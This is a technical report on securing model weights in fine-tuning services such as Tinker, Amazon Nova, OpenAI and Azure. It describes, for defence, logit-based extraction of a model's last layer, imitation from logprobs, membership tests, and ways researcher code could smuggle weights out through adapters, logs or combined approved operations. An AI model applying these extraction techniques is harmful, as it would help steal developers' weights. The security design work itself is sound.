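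Thinking Machines says a custom loss takes 1.5 times the computation of a built-in one. An ordinary call makes one forward and one backward pass, which take about the same computation when only an adapter is being trained, and a custom loss adds another forward pass. For full fine-tuning, the increase would be closer to a third, because the backward pass also computes gradients for all the base weights.

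On Tinker, training with a custom loss can take up to three times as long as with a built-in one, which Tinker's developer attributes to how it schedules the operations. In November 2025 Tinker ran training in cycles of about ten seconds, and a request that arrived late had to wait for the next cycle. A program with a built-in loss can queue its requests in advance, but a program with a custom loss can't request the backward pass until it has received the logprobs.

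### What crosses the boundary

The researcher receives few numbers during training. The table compares them with what a service could return for a text of 1,000 tokens, assuming four bytes per number and a model with a trillion weights, a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens.

| Returned data | Size |
|---|---|
| One logprob per token | 4 kilobytes |
| The last layer's inputs | 33 megabytes |
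| Logits for the whole vocabulary | 512 megabytes |
| The gradient for a rank-32 adapter | about 31 gigabytes |
| The gradient for all the weights | 4 terabytes |

Logits are the raw scores the model gives to every possible next token before converting them into probabilities. A logprob is one token's logit minus a normalising term that depends on all the logits.

Gradients reveal more than logits do, because they carry activations and error signals from inside the network. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues cite a 2019 result in which an attacker with access to gradients could copy a small two-layer network almost bit for bit. They explain that such attacks don't scale to production language models, because these are far larger, take tokens as input and contain components the method can't handle. Still, keeping gradients on the server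 removes access that has been enough to copy a simple network.

Tinker's custom loss functions accept only logprobs as input. A researcher therefore also can't use one to penalise the size of the modified weight matrix, which would put traces of the base weights into the adapter.

The customer controls the optimizer's settings, and one of them affects the secrecy of the base weights. Adam adds a small constant to its estimate of the usual gradient size to prevent division by zero. A constant much larger than the estimate would make Adam behave like plain gradient descent, which leaves clearer traces in the adapter. A service for a closed model should therefore fix this constant.

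The server never receives the researcher's loss function, but it does receive every token and its weight, so it can log what the training rewards and penalises. Large negative weights on refusals, for example, would be a clear warning. Disguised harmful fine-tuning is harder to catch, and Redwood Research regards it as unsettled whether a developer can prevent or detect it.

### What logits once revealed

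The last layer of a language model multiplies a list of h internal numbers, g, by a matrix W to produce the logits, z = Wg. W has one row for each token in the vocabulary but only h columns, where h is the model's width. Every list of logits is therefore a weighted sum of the same h columns. If the width is 2 and the vocabulary has 4 tokens, each list has four numbers, but an observer who has seen two independent lists can write every later one as a combination of them. The maximum number of independent lists equals the width, and these lists span the same space as the columns of W.

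Carlini and colleagues used this in 2024 to recover the last layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20 in queries. The models are 1,024 and 2,048 numbers wide. The researchers also found the width of gpt-3.5-turbo for under $200 and estimated that recovering its whole last layer would cost less than $2,000. For five of six open models, they found the width exactly or to within one. For GPT-2 Small, the method gave 757 instead of 768 because that model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

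The recovery is exact only up to a change of coordinates. Replacing W with WG and g with G⁻¹g, for any invertible matrix G, leaves every output unchanged, so no one can tell from the outputs alone which version the developer has. The normalisation before the last layer narrows the ambiguity to a rotation. In a model with a trillion weights, a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 128,000, the last layer would hold about 0.1% of the weights.

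The attack depended on interfaces that returned detailed logprobs or let customers adjust the scores of chosen tokens (logit bias). Carlini and colleagues got OpenAI's approval before extracting its layers and deleted the data afterwards. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder or more expensive. Finlayson, Swayamdipta and Ren (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, showed that the same structure could reveal when a provider had updated a model. They warned that the more effective protections either interfered with legitimate uses of logit bias or required expensive changes to the model's architecture.

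By October 2025, OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that still gave access to logprobs, and only for a few models, according to *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025). *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) reports that the specific queries used in the 2024 attack no longer work on major models. It proposes slightly altering the logits as a further defence.

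*The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026), a short note by an independent researcher, gives the clearest explanation of why the attack stopped at the last layer. Khilar worked with tiny artificial models, and in one of them he could change 1,792 of the 2,048 numbers in a matrix below the last layer without affecting any output. The inputs never exercised those parts of the matrix, so no number of queries could have recovered them. Inputs to a real language model exercise far more of its weights, and Khilar leaves a proof for realistic models to future work.

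These results concern models that stay fixed while an attacker queries them. A researcher using a fine-tuning service can also change the adapter between queries and see how this affects the logprobs. This might distinguish sets of weights that give identical outputs when the model is fixed, but there seems to be no published test of it.

### Logprobs from a closed model

Ordinary training probably reveals almost nothing about the last layer. If the service returns K logprobs at each position in a text, they depend on the last layer and on h internal numbers that the user doesn't know, so each new position adds K equations and h unknowns. With K at 1 and h at 8,192, collecting more text only makes the system more underdetermined. This assumes that the user has no other information about the internal numbers.

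The sampling call is less restrictive. Thinking Machines' *SamplingClient* lets the user request logprobs for the most likely tokens or for any tokens she names, and she can repeat a prompt with different tokens. The server limits each request, but not how much she can learn from many requests. A service for a closed model would have to count the different tokens scored for each prompt across all requests, and stop well before the count reached the model's width.

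Adding noise to the logprobs would give limited protection. In Khilar's toy model, noise as large as the logits themselves did not hide the width, although the error in the recovered layer grew in proportion to the noise. The shapes of a released adapter's matrices reveal the width anyway. Noise also makes the derivatives of custom losses less accurate. In the example with (l₁ − l₂)², an error of 0.01 in each logprob could change the derivatives by up to 4%, while a built-in loss computed on the server would not be affected.

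Returning only loss values would not hide the logprobs either. The researcher sets each token's weight in the loss, so if she gives one token a weight of 1 and the others 0, the loss is that token's logprob with the sign reversed. By repeating this for each token, she would get the same numbers. A service can slow this down by rounding the loss or reporting it only for large batches, but a custom loss needs the individual logprobs.

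Imitation is probably a greater risk than recovery of the last layer, because a good imitation can produce text without the rest of the original network. *From Models to Services* (2026), a review of attacks on hosted models, distinguishes exact recovery of weights from imitation, in which someone trains a cheaper model on the outputs. Logprobs make imitation more efficient because they give the original model's probabilities for several alternatives at each position as well as for the token it chose. Thinking Machines' documentation includes an example that trains a Qwen model with 30 billion weights on the 20 most likely tokens from one with 235 billion. A closed-model service could reduce this risk by leaving out the lists of most likely tokens and returning logprobs only for the targets used in training.

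Logprobs can also expose training data. Tinker's sampling call returns them for both the base and the tuned model, and Ran and colleagues' best membership test on Llama 2 needed nothing else. Anyone allowed to query another team's adapter this way might be able to run that test.

These numbers can even leak information about the model's input. *What do your logits know?* (2026) shows that the top 20 logits were enough to guess, better than chance, attributes of the input that the query had not asked about. This would matter if the service put confidential instructions in front of the researcher's prompt, but it matters little when she wrote the whole input herself.

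### Research the calls cannot express

A custom loss can't depend on anything inside the model. For example, a researcher can't use one to train a model so that a detector reading its activations can recognise deception, or to penalise certain patterns of neuron activity. The chain rule would still work if the service returned activations and accepted their derivatives. But the service would then send 8,192 numbers per token for each layer instead of one logprob, exposing the internal values that the design withholds.

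Tinker supports only the Adam optimizer. The researcher can change the learning rate at every step, but she can't try a new rule for turning gradients into updates, because she doesn't have the gradients. She also can't add a layer or change how attention works, since no call alters the architecture. She can't use losses that depend on gradients, because the second pass uses only first derivatives. Losses over the whole vocabulary must be computed over a limited set of tokens.

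Redwood Research thinks much of the remaining work can use less dangerous models. In its post, it suggests small models or early checkpoints for work on optimizers and training speed, and small models for most pretraining experiments. Work on quantization may need the final model. Research on model internals is the main exception.

Tinker's restriction to adapters is easier to remove. Redwood notes that the same calls could train all the weights, though the service could then no longer save computing time by handling several users' adapters together. Together AI's *API Reference* documents a server with nearly identical calls that can open either an adapter session or a full-weight session. With full-weight training, the service would still keep the full checkpoint on its own machines, and the researcher would see the same few numbers.

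### Who uses this design

Other companies have adopted Tinker's interface in their services for outside customers. Fireworks AI documents the custom-loss call and optim_step using Tinker's own client library, and Baseten uses a similar data format with several weighted targets per position.

For closed models, the documented examples gave users less control. OpenAI's self-serve training service, which it is now closing, ran only OpenAI's own algorithms. Some frontier developers may have an interface like Tinker's for their own staff. If Redwood's 90% guess was right, such interfaces handled at most a small share of the work in October 2025. Redwood also observes that researchers at these companies have readily switched from hosting models themselves to using a central server for generating text, which is some reason to expect that they would accept one for training too.

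## Researcher-supplied code that runs beside the weights

Some experiments, such as losses on activations and new optimizers, don't fit a fixed set of calls, so their code has to run where the training runs. Letting researchers upload that code removes the separation between researchers and weights that the service was built to provide.

### What code inside the training process can reach

All the code in a process (a running program) shares the same memory. During training, that memory holds the base weights, the adapter, the gradients and the current batch of data. A custom loss function may need only the model's predictions, but Python, the language of most training software, doesn't restrict a function to the values it receives. A loss function that runs in the training process can therefore read everything in that memory.

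The function also has the permissions of the service's account. If that account can open several models, the researcher's code can too, and it may also reach the adapters that other teams have stored. A service that trains several users' adapters on one loaded copy of the base would expose each user's data to the other users' code. Custom code therefore needs separate machines, and the service loses the savings from sharing a loaded model.

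Code with this access could place base weights in anything the service returns, including adapters, logs and error messages. Checking an adapter's tensor names, shapes and starting values is useful only when the service's own code does the training. If a researcher's code takes part, an adapter could pass every check and still contain pieces of the base model. Its size limits how much it could carry, so limits on outgoing data matter more for these jobs than for most others.

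The service's records also become less reliable, because the code could alter any log its own process writes. An investigator would need records from outside that process, such as the network's count of the data each job sent.

### Four ways to admit researchers' choices

| Design | What the researcher's code can read | What it can send out | Research it permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice from a menu | Nothing, since she submits only settings | Nothing | Standard training on her own data and goals |
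| Reward function in a sandbox | The model's text and her own reference answers | A score for each answer | Reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can score |
| Reviewed and signed code | Whatever the reviewers allow, including weights and activations | The outputs the reviewers approved | New losses and optimizers, and planned studies of the model's internals |
| Unrestricted code | Everything in the process | Anything the service returns or the process can reach | Any experiment |

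### Choosing from a menu

OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning let customers choose among scoring methods, called graders. According to OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the platform samples several answers to each prompt, scores them with the customer's grader and updates the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's code does the sampling and the updates.

OpenAI's *Graders* describes the available graders. A string check tests whether the answer matches or contains a reference text, and a similarity grader measures how close the two are. A model grader uses another OpenAI model to score the answer according to the customer's instructions. The customer can combine several grades with a formula.

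In OpenAI's example, a model answers questions about a fictional company's security with a label (yes, no or needs review) and an explanation. A string check scores the label 1 if it is correct and 0 if not, another model scores the explanation from 0 to 1, and a formula averages the two scores.

The formula is the closest thing to code in this arrangement, and it can contain only five arithmetic operators and eight functions, such as the minimum and the logarithm. It can't open a file or start another program, so nobody needs to review it.

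Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers a wider menu than OpenAI did, with prepared recipes for training Amazon's Nova models. AWS's *Customizing Amazon Nova models on SageMaker AI* lists supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning, using adapters or updating all the weights, as well as continued pretraining on new text. A researcher can change a recipe's settings but can't test a training method that no recipe contains.

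### Reward functions in a separate sandbox

OpenAI let customers write a grader in Python, which it ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment for untrusted code. The grader received the model's output and the matching row of the customer's dataset, and returned a number. An error or an invalid result counted as 0. The code could be at most 256 kilobytes, had no network access, and could run for up to two minutes with two gigabytes of memory and a fixed list of software packages.

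Even a hostile grader of this kind would expose very little about the weights, because it doesn't receive them or any logprobs or activations. Its author already has the dataset, and without a network connection the code can't send the model's text anywhere. A researcher could still use the grades to train the model to give harmful answers, and OpenAI screened the training data automatically for this kind of misuse. Protecting the weights also depends on the code not escaping its sandbox, so a developer should run the sandbox on a separate machine that has no credentials for the weights.

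AWS runs the reward function in the customer's own account. Its Chinese-language guide, *您的 Amazon 环境中的自定义奖励函数*, requires a function on Lambda, Amazon's service for short programs, that takes the model's response and returns a score. According to *Setting up reward functions for Amazon Nova models*, the function can run for up to 15 minutes and call outside services. A customer could use it to check an answer against her company's database, which OpenAI's sandbox would not allow.

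This keeps customers' code well away from the weights, but the model's text leaves the training system, and the reward function can send it anywhere. That may be acceptable for a commercial model whose customers can read its outputs anyway. A frontier developer has more reason to worry, because a rival could train an imitation on enough of the text, and a model being tested for dangerous skills may write dangerous text. The developer could keep Amazon's division of work but run the reward functions on an internal network.

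Reward functions can also come with an environment in which the model acts over several turns. AWS's *Custom reward functions for multi-turn reinforcement learning with Amazon Nova Forge* (2026) describes one that runs in containers the customer manages, with the word game Wordle as the default example. The model may write code that the environment runs. The cloud company CoreWeave warns that such code can change files on the machine that runs it and reach the network. It recommends a temporary sandbox for each attempt, with a reward based on the final state, such as whether the tests pass. The model's code therefore needs the same isolation from the weights as the researcher's own code.

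By late 2026 this design was better established at Amazon than at OpenAI. AWS introduced reinforcement fine-tuning on Bedrock in December 2025, starting with Nova 2 Lite (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock now supports reinforcement fine-tuning delivering 66% accuracy gains on average*, 2025). The multi-turn version requires a subscription to AWS's Nova Forge programme.

OpenAI is retiring graders along with the rest of its fine-tuning platform. Its reinforcement fine-tuning supported only o4-mini, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* gave 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for that model and its fine-tuned versions. Existing customers therefore seem to lose reinforcement fine-tuning more than two months before OpenAI stops accepting other training jobs. Microsoft sells almost the same service on its Azure cloud. In mid-2026, its *Reinforcement fine-tuning* listed o4-mini and, by invitation only, GPT-5. Microsoft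 was also testing a grader that calls a customer's own server, a design close to Amazon's.

### Reviewed and signed code in a weight enclave

When code has to read the weights or activations to do its job, a developer can restrict which code runs instead of what the code sees. The most detailed public proposal is version 0.1 of the draft SL5 standard (March 2026), in which Thiergart and colleagues set out defences against attacks by the most capable states. Security staff from several frontier developers took part, but the draft is not binding, and according to its acknowledgements, the people listed there do not necessarily endorse all of it.

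The draft puts a developer's most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections. Within that network, smaller isolated zones called weight enclaves hold every system that needs direct access to the weights, including those for training, fine-tuning, inference (running the model) and research on the model's internal workings. Each enclave must stay within one physical facility. Models that pose less risk can run outside.

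An enclave runs only programs on an approved list. Each program must be tested, evaluated and signed before deployment. A digital signature is a code computed from the program's exact contents with a secret key, so changing a single character of the program makes the signature invalid. The draft also requires the accelerators, the chips that do the model's arithmetic, to check the signature of every program before running it, even small programs that perform a single operation such as one matrix multiplication.

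Under these rules, a researcher would write a new loss on activations outside the enclave and test it on a less sensitive model. Reviewers would read the code to check which values it uses and what it writes out. The developer would then sign it, and the training machines in the enclave would accept that exact version. If the researcher later changed one line, she would need a new signature.

A signature proves that a program is the one the reviewers approved, but not that they understood it. It also doesn't cover instructions that the program reads after it starts, which is why the draft bans interactive coding environments in the enclaves. These environments run whatever the user types, so signing one would approve code that no reviewer had seen. A signed training program that loads extra code from the researcher's settings file has the same problem, so reviewers have to make sure that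 the settings can contain only numbers and choices from a list.

Under the draft, experiments written by AI models run on the wider network outside the enclaves, in confined machines with few privileges, and don't need full human review. Thiergart and colleagues allow this because their main use case is a developer close to automating its AI research, where models write and run many experiments. Human reviewers would probably struggle to keep up. The draft also warns that attackers may write code specifically to fool language models used as code reviewers, so using another model as the reviewer would not solve the problem.

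Experiments outside the enclave could still involve the most capable model, because the draft lets programming interfaces cross the boundary. An AI agent could train an adapter on that model by sending fixed calls to a service inside, while its own code stayed outside. Such a service would suit the draft's rules well, though the draft doesn't describe one. The draft does suggest that a capable model in the enclave could send out a high-level plan for an experiment for less capable models to carry out.

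### Approved operations that leak in combination

Reviewing each program separately may not be enough. Thiergart and colleagues warn of composition attacks, in which an attacker arranges individually approved operations so that together they carry data out. The draft mainly covers an attacker who controls the host, the ordinary computer that tells the accelerator which operations to run. Signatures prevent this attacker from adding new operations, but he can still choose the order of the approved ones.

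A researcher using a library of approved functions is in a similar position. RAND's function that returns one weight could easily be in that library. Fifty functions make 2,500 ordered pairs and 125,000 ordered triples, counting repeats, far more than anyone can review one by one.

The draft names two possible remedies, both for the accelerator:

- Task sequence verification has the chip's built-in software check that operations run in an approved order. The draft refers to a 2024 research design called Ascend-CC, which does this without trusting the host's processor.
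- Fused kernels combine many small operations into larger programs, which the developer verifies for leaks both separately and together. The host then has fewer pieces to rearrange. This needs no cooperation from chip makers, but it may give the developer more work.

Ordinary fine-tuning suits both remedies fairly well, because a job repeats the same training step thousands of times. Each step runs the model forward, computes the loss, runs the model backward and updates the weights, so a developer can approve that sequence once. A new loss changes one part of the sequence, which the developer would have to approve or verify again. Both remedies are much harder to apply to research on a model's internals, because researchers often choose the next operation based on the result of the last one.

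According to the draft, existing commercial accelerators have no mechanism to prevent composition attacks. The draft also leaves open whether the proposed mechanisms are feasible for training, fine-tuning and research on model internals. A developer that adopted signing today would therefore still be exposed to this kind of leak, and would need to limit outgoing data as a second defence.

### What the restrictions cost researchers

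Review slows down work that depends on many small changes. A researcher might revise a new loss twenty times in an afternoon, which would take a month if reviewers needed one working day for each revision. She can avoid most of the delay by revising the loss on an open-weight model and submitting only the version that works. But some faults appear only on the full-size model, and each fix then needs another review.

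Even without human reviewers, checks and limits can slow work considerably. *OpenAI now has an RL API which is broadly accessible*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, describes early use of OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning. One of the smallest possible jobs, with 14 training prompts, took two hours. The author estimated that it would have taken about 20 minutes without startup, data validation and the check of the final model against OpenAI's usage policies. The platform allowed only four such jobs a day by default.

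The post lists experiments that the graders ruled out. Customers could not train a model on multi-turn tasks, call a language model from the Python code, or use people, other companies' models or their own fine-tuned models as graders. The author thought the automatic moderation might interfere with some safety research, although OpenAI might agree to remove it. He still recommended the service to safety researchers because the available graders covered a wide range of tasks. Amazon's external functions and multi-turn environments remove some of these limits without moving code closer to the weights, so those limits were specific to OpenAI's product.

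An isolated network would restrict reward functions further. The SL5 draft prohibits outside connections, so a function that calls an external service, which Amazon permits, could not run there. Training data from outside would first have to wait in a separate area for automated screening, and people would review anything the screening flagged.

Debugging is also harder when the researcher can't log in to the machine. AWS's *Limitations of customizing Amazon Nova models* says that customers can't connect to the main training machine to look at memory use or check the training steps, "due to security controls in place". For the same reason, AWS can't keep machines ready between jobs, so each job has to wait for machines to start. AWS supports only TensorBoard for viewing a training job's metrics.

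AWS has since partly fixed this in its restricted instance groups, the special clusters for training Nova at large scale. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker HyperPod now provides comprehensive observability for Restricted Instance Groups* (2026) describes a dashboard with processor and network use, logs for each training step, pipeline errors and Python tracebacks, which show the lines of code running when a program failed. This is probably enough to diagnose most failures in standard training.

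A service could offer the same dashboard to researchers with reviewed code, as long as the reviewers also check what the code writes to the logs. Unreviewed code running beside the weights could also leak information through detailed error reports, so the service would have to limit those reports to a few fixed messages. Researchers with the most experimental code would then get less help fixing it than other researchers.

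### When to make exceptions

Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, has the strongest case for an exception. A researcher may notice an odd pattern of activations, guess what causes it and test the guess a few minutes later. She can't submit the code for review in advance because she doesn't yet know what code she will need. Smaller models may not show the pattern, and some of this work aims to find out whether the most capable model is deceiving its users. A rule that stopped the work would make the weights safer from theft, but the developer would learn less about its model.

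Engineers who maintain large training runs have a similar claim when a run fails and they need to inspect its live memory. Researchers may also get round a rule they find unworkable, perhaps by persuading someone to make an unofficial copy of the weights. An official exception, run on a machine the developer controls, is safer than such a workaround.

The argument against exceptions is that attackers will look for them. If twelve people can run any code beside the weights, a thief who learns this can target their accounts, and an AI agent working under one of those accounts would have the same access. The SL5 draft bans interactive coding without exception, even for interpretability. A developer defending itself against state intelligence services may have to give up interactive interpretability work, but one aiming for RAND's SL3 would probably lose more by banning it than it would gain.

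An exception can also be much narrower than the old practice of letting researchers load the weights in their own scripts. The developer can require the session to run inside the enclave, end on a fixed date and involve a second authorised person, much as the SL5 draft requires for sensitive operations on the weights. It can bar AI agents from these sessions. If researchers often request the same kind of session, the developer has reason to build a reviewed tool for it, so that they no longer need an exception.

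Every adapter, checkpoint or data file from a session with unreviewed code should get the same protection as the base weights, whatever its size or format, because nobody can tell from the file what the code put in it. A researcher could still take her findings out of the enclave as a short text or a table of twenty numbers, since a second person can read those and judge whether they make sense, which no one can do with an adapter of a hundred million numbers. If she needs the adapter itself outside the enclave, the service should retrain it with reviewed code.

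## How fine-tuned models are stored, shared and loaded again

When a fine-tuning job ends, the researcher usually wants to test the tuned model, train it further or show it to colleagues. The service can send her the file of tuned weights, or keep the file and give her a handle, an identifier she includes in requests to use the model. A service that sends the file can't see what she does with it or take it back, while one that keeps it can check, log or refuse each request.

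### Tinker hands over the file

According to Thinking Machines' *Manage Checkpoints*, Tinker users can save checkpoints for resuming training, generating text or downloading. Each checkpoint gets a path, which the user's programs use to load it on Tinker's servers. In an example from *tinker checkpoint*, Thinking Machines' guide to the command-line tool, a training checkpoint takes up 306 megabytes and one for generating text takes up 102. The factor of three makes sense because the training checkpoint also holds Adam's two running averages for every number in the adapter.

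To download an adapter, the user's program requests a temporary link to each file. The example code fetches the files without further login, so anyone who has a link can probably download that file until the link expires. The command-line tool can also upload the adapter to Hugging Face, where it stays private unless the user chooses otherwise.

Thinking Machines loses little by handing over these files, because anyone can download the base models, including the company's own model, Inkling. Axios reported in *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) that Inkling's full weights are on Hugging Face.

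If the base model is closed, a researcher who downloaded an adapter could only study its weights or load it back into the service. Most researchers therefore lose little when the developer keeps such adapters on its servers.

### Amazon Nova keeps the file

Amazon's Nova models are closed, and AWS stores customers' tuned versions itself. According to AWS's *Amazon Nova customization on SageMaker training jobs* (November 2025), SageMaker, AWS's service for training and running models, writes the checkpoint to a storage bucket (a named container for files) that Amazon manages. The customer gets the checkpoint's location and can pass it to an evaluation job.

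The customer can also pass the tuned model to Bedrock without handling the checkpoint herself. AWS's *Import a SageMaker AI-trained Amazon Nova model* explains that Bedrock checks the files and copies them from the Amazon-managed bucket. The account Bedrock works under needs permission to read that bucket. The customer then queries the model like any other Bedrock model.

In February 2026, AWS let customers run fully fine-tuned Nova models on SageMaker as well. Customers can choose the type and number of machines and the length of text the model accepts, according to AWS's *Announcing Amazon SageMaker Inference for custom Amazon Nova models*. The customer gives SageMaker the model's location, and the machines download the files and start Amazon's own serving software. AWS's example code cuts that software off from the network. The code also requests logprobs, including those of the two most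 likely tokens at each position, so a customer who cannot get the model files can still collect data for imitating the model.

The February change matters for weight security because a full fine-tune is nearly a copy of the base. Bedrock's pay-per-use option accepts only LoRA models, according to AWS's *Customizing with SageMaker Python SDK*, so many customers can share one copy of the base. A fully fine-tuned model needs its own machines, each holding a full-size checkpoint.

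Nova Forge, which AWS launched in December 2025, lets customers start from pre-training, mid-training or post-training checkpoints of the model and mix their own data with Amazon's (AWS, *Amazon Nova Forge*, 2025). Some of these checkpoints may predate safety training. By giving customers only a handle to the checkpoints, AWS can sell further training on them without releasing them. According to AWS's setup guide, access requires a subscription tag on the account role that the customer signs in with.

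AWS does not appear to let customers read the weights of a tuned Nova model, but it explicitly rules this out for only one kind of job. For models tuned by multi-turn reinforcement learning on AWS-managed machines, AWS's *Restricted Model Packages* says that the data "cannot be downloaded, exported, or viewed directly". The customer gets only an identifier and can grant or refuse permission to use it, but only trusted parts of the platform can create a restricted model package.

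For supervised and ordinary reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer gets a storage path instead. The path alone doesn't let anyone read the weights, so access depends on the permissions Amazon sets on its bucket. The February announcement is confusing here because its example code has a placeholder that looks like a path in the customer's own bucket. Info-Tech Research Group, a consultancy, notes that AWS's documentation describes no way to export weights from Nova Forge.

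Restricted packages were less flexible than paths at first. According to AWS's documentation in September 2026, customers could evaluate these packages, but the ability to start another job from one was still planned for that quarter. Once this works, the customer's training code will receive the files as if it had loaded them from ordinary storage, and AWS says this won't expose the checkpoint. That is possible only if customers can't add their own instructions to the code that opens the files. An internal service that accepts researchers' code would have to meet the same condition to keep its checkpoints hidden.

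### Keys that carry over to later jobs

AWS encrypts stored Nova models, and on SageMaker training jobs customers can supply their own key, which AWS's key management service holds. They must supply the same key to train the model further or move it to Bedrock. If they lose the key, they can't use the model again. On HyperPod, AWS's service for large training clusters, customers can't use their own keys for the managed bucket, according to AWS's *Amazon Nova customization on SageMaker HyperPod*.

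A customer's encryption key mainly lets her control who can use a model that may contain traces of her training data. It doesn't protect the base weights from her. Reading an encrypted file requires both the file and permission to decrypt it, and for Nova, the bucket's access restrictions keep her from getting the file.

A more detailed scheme appears in AWS's *Encryption at rest for multi-turn reinforcement learning*, which covers such jobs in general and puts their adapters in the customer's own bucket. Suppose job 2 continues from job 1:

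1. Job 2 gets a write grant, a temporary permission to encrypt and decrypt its own checkpoints.
2. If job 1 also used a customer's key, job 2 gets a read grant, which lets it decrypt job 1's checkpoint but not write new data under job 1's name.
3. Each encrypted checkpoint is tied to the identifier of the job that made it, and a request to decrypt it must state that identifier.
4. AWS withdraws both grants when job 2 ends.

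The key service's log then shows which job encrypted or decrypted which data. This arrangement would suit an internal service well, because a worker process that an attacker took over could open only the files its current job needed. Customers can weaken this protection by allowing grants for any job in their account, which AWS tells them to do because a rule that allows grants for only one named job makes the next job fail.

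### Handles at Microsoft and OpenAI

Azure OpenAI also identifies a tuned model by a name, which contains the base model's name and date followed by a unique code. Each saved checkpoint has its own identifier. Microsoft lets a customer deploy the model in another region, or even in another organisation's Azure account if they provide login tokens for both accounts. A colleague elsewhere can therefore run the model without either person handling a model file.

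Microsoft's service still copies the weights itself. For one type of deployment, Microsoft warns that it may temporarily store custom weights outside the customer's geographic area. Its global training option may also copy the finished weights to another region. A developer following the SL5 draft would have to turn off such copying, because under the draft each weight enclave stays within one facility.

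Microsoft states that when a customer tunes a model from its wider catalogue and runs it through a programming interface, the resulting model "can't be downloaded" and belongs to that customer alone. OpenAI's *Checkpoints* shows that the company's interface lists a job's checkpoints as named objects that are ready to use. Closed-model services thus let customers refer to a tuned model by name, but they differ in how plainly they promise that the model file will stay on their servers.

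### Keeping adapters apart from the base

An internal service can store adapters separately from the base model and combine them only in memory. Tinker's users can serve their downloaded models this way. Thinking Machines' *Tutorial 502* recommends this over merging the adapter into the base for two common serving programs. Its example adapter, for an open Qwen model with 4 billion weights, is a 146-megabyte file.

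Storing adapters separately from the base weights helps security because the two stores can have different keys and readers. Only the accounts that train and serve models need to read the base weights, so backup programs and administrators of the adapter store don't need access to them. A thief who copied the whole adapter store still couldn't run the models without the base weights.

A full fine-tune is harder to separate from the base weights. The service could store it as an XOR file and rebuild the checkpoint in memory, but each rebuild takes time. The service must also keep the exact base file for as long as it keeps any XOR file. A developer with a few full fine-tunes might prefer to store them whole beside the base.

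### Permissions for each artifact

A service that keeps the file can give different people different permissions for the same model.

| Permission | What it allows | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Run | Sending prompts to the tuned model | Misuse, imitation and tests for training data |
| Continue training | Starting a new job from it | A new model that escapes the old one's restrictions |
| Share | Letting other people run or train it | Too many users, or the wrong ones |
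| Export | Receiving the file | Permanent loss of control |
| Delete | Removing it from storage | Loss of evidence after a theft |

Most researchers need only the first two permissions, and only for their own team's models. Export could require a second person's approval. When someone deletes a model, the service could hide the files for a few weeks before erasing them, because a thief with a researcher's account might delete the model he had copied to make the theft harder to trace.

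Sharing in Tinker is much coarser. The owner of a training run can publish a checkpoint, which lets other Tinker users load it from its path, and can later unpublish it. Thinking Machines' *tinker_cookbook.scripts.copy_checkpoint* describes a script that loads another user's training checkpoint and saves it as a new one owned by the user who ran the script. The original owner can unpublish or delete her own checkpoint but has no control over the copy, and an internal service would have the same problem.

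### Records of origin and labels that pass on

A service has to know where a model came from to decide how to protect it. The settings file in Thinking Machines' tutorial lists the base model, the rank and the adapted layers, but not the training data. Tinker lets users attach notes to a checkpoint, such as the step number, but users may leave them out. AWS's standard policy for customers who tune models includes permissions for lineage tracking, which records how models and datasets relate to one another.

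An internal service runs the fine-tuning job, so it can write this record itself. The record should include the identifiers of the base model and of any earlier fine-tune, the version of the training code, the random seed and a hash of the data. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, so it changes if anyone edits the file. The dataset's name is not enough, because someone could replace the data and keep the name.

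The record also lets restrictions pass from one model to the next. A simple rule is

label of new model = strictest label among its starting model, data and code.

Suppose an adapter for writing database queries has label 2 on a scale of 1 to 4. A colleague trains it further on examples of software attacks, which have label 4, so the result gets label 4. Someone else then trains that model on customer-service conversations, which have label 1. The new model keeps label 4, because harmless training may not remove the ability to attack software. A model that merges two adapters gets the stricter of their labels.

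Under this rule, labels never go down, so after a year or two of chained jobs, much of the store could have label 4. Researchers would then ask for broad permissions, which would make the labels useless. The service needs a way to lower a label, such as a dangerous-capability test that a second person reviews. It should also keep labels in its own database, because anyone who can edit a settings file can change a label written there.

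The rule can miss abilities that neither parent model had. If one adapter improves the model's planning and another its programming, a model with both might be better at breaking into computers than a model with only one. The service should therefore repeat its capability tests on merged models and on models produced by long chains of fine-tuning jobs.

### Retention, deletion and stray copies

Tinker keeps a checkpoint until the user deletes it, unless they set an expiry time of one hour to ten years. An example in its command-line tool's documentation lists three of 1,792 checkpoints, and all three have "Never" as their expiry date. That many full checkpoints of a model with a trillion weights would take up about 3.6 petabytes.

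A better default for an internal service is to delete checkpoints after a few weeks unless someone renews them. If the service has kept a record of the job's data, code and seed, a researcher can rerun the job to replace a deleted checkpoint, though the results may differ slightly. Researchers should therefore renew any checkpoint that a paper or safety decision will depend on.

Removing a model from use does not delete it. Azure deletes the deployment of a tuned OpenAI model after 15 days without requests, but the model stays in storage, free of charge, and the customer can deploy it again. Microsoft plans to stop training for GPT-4.1 when the base model retires and to end deployments of tuned versions a year later, but the date deployments end is not necessarily the date it erases the files.

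Nova customers can't empty the Amazon-managed bucket themselves because AWS keeps them out of it. AWS's *Amazon Nova customization FAQs* tells them to contact AWS support, so deletion depends on a person answering a request. An internal service could let researchers request a deletion through the handle and carry it out automatically.

Deleting a model, even promptly, removes only the main file. AWS lists other files that a multi-turn training job writes, including checkpoints for resuming, transcripts of the model's attempts, and traces in its experiment-tracking software. Serving machines download their own copies when they start. Researchers may also copy a model into an evaluation folder to compare versions, often on a server with looser rules. Restricted packages don't need to be copied there, because the evaluation job passes on the model's identifier and AWS's platform fetches the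 model. When a user downloads a training checkpoint, Tinker makes a temporary export and deletes it afterwards.

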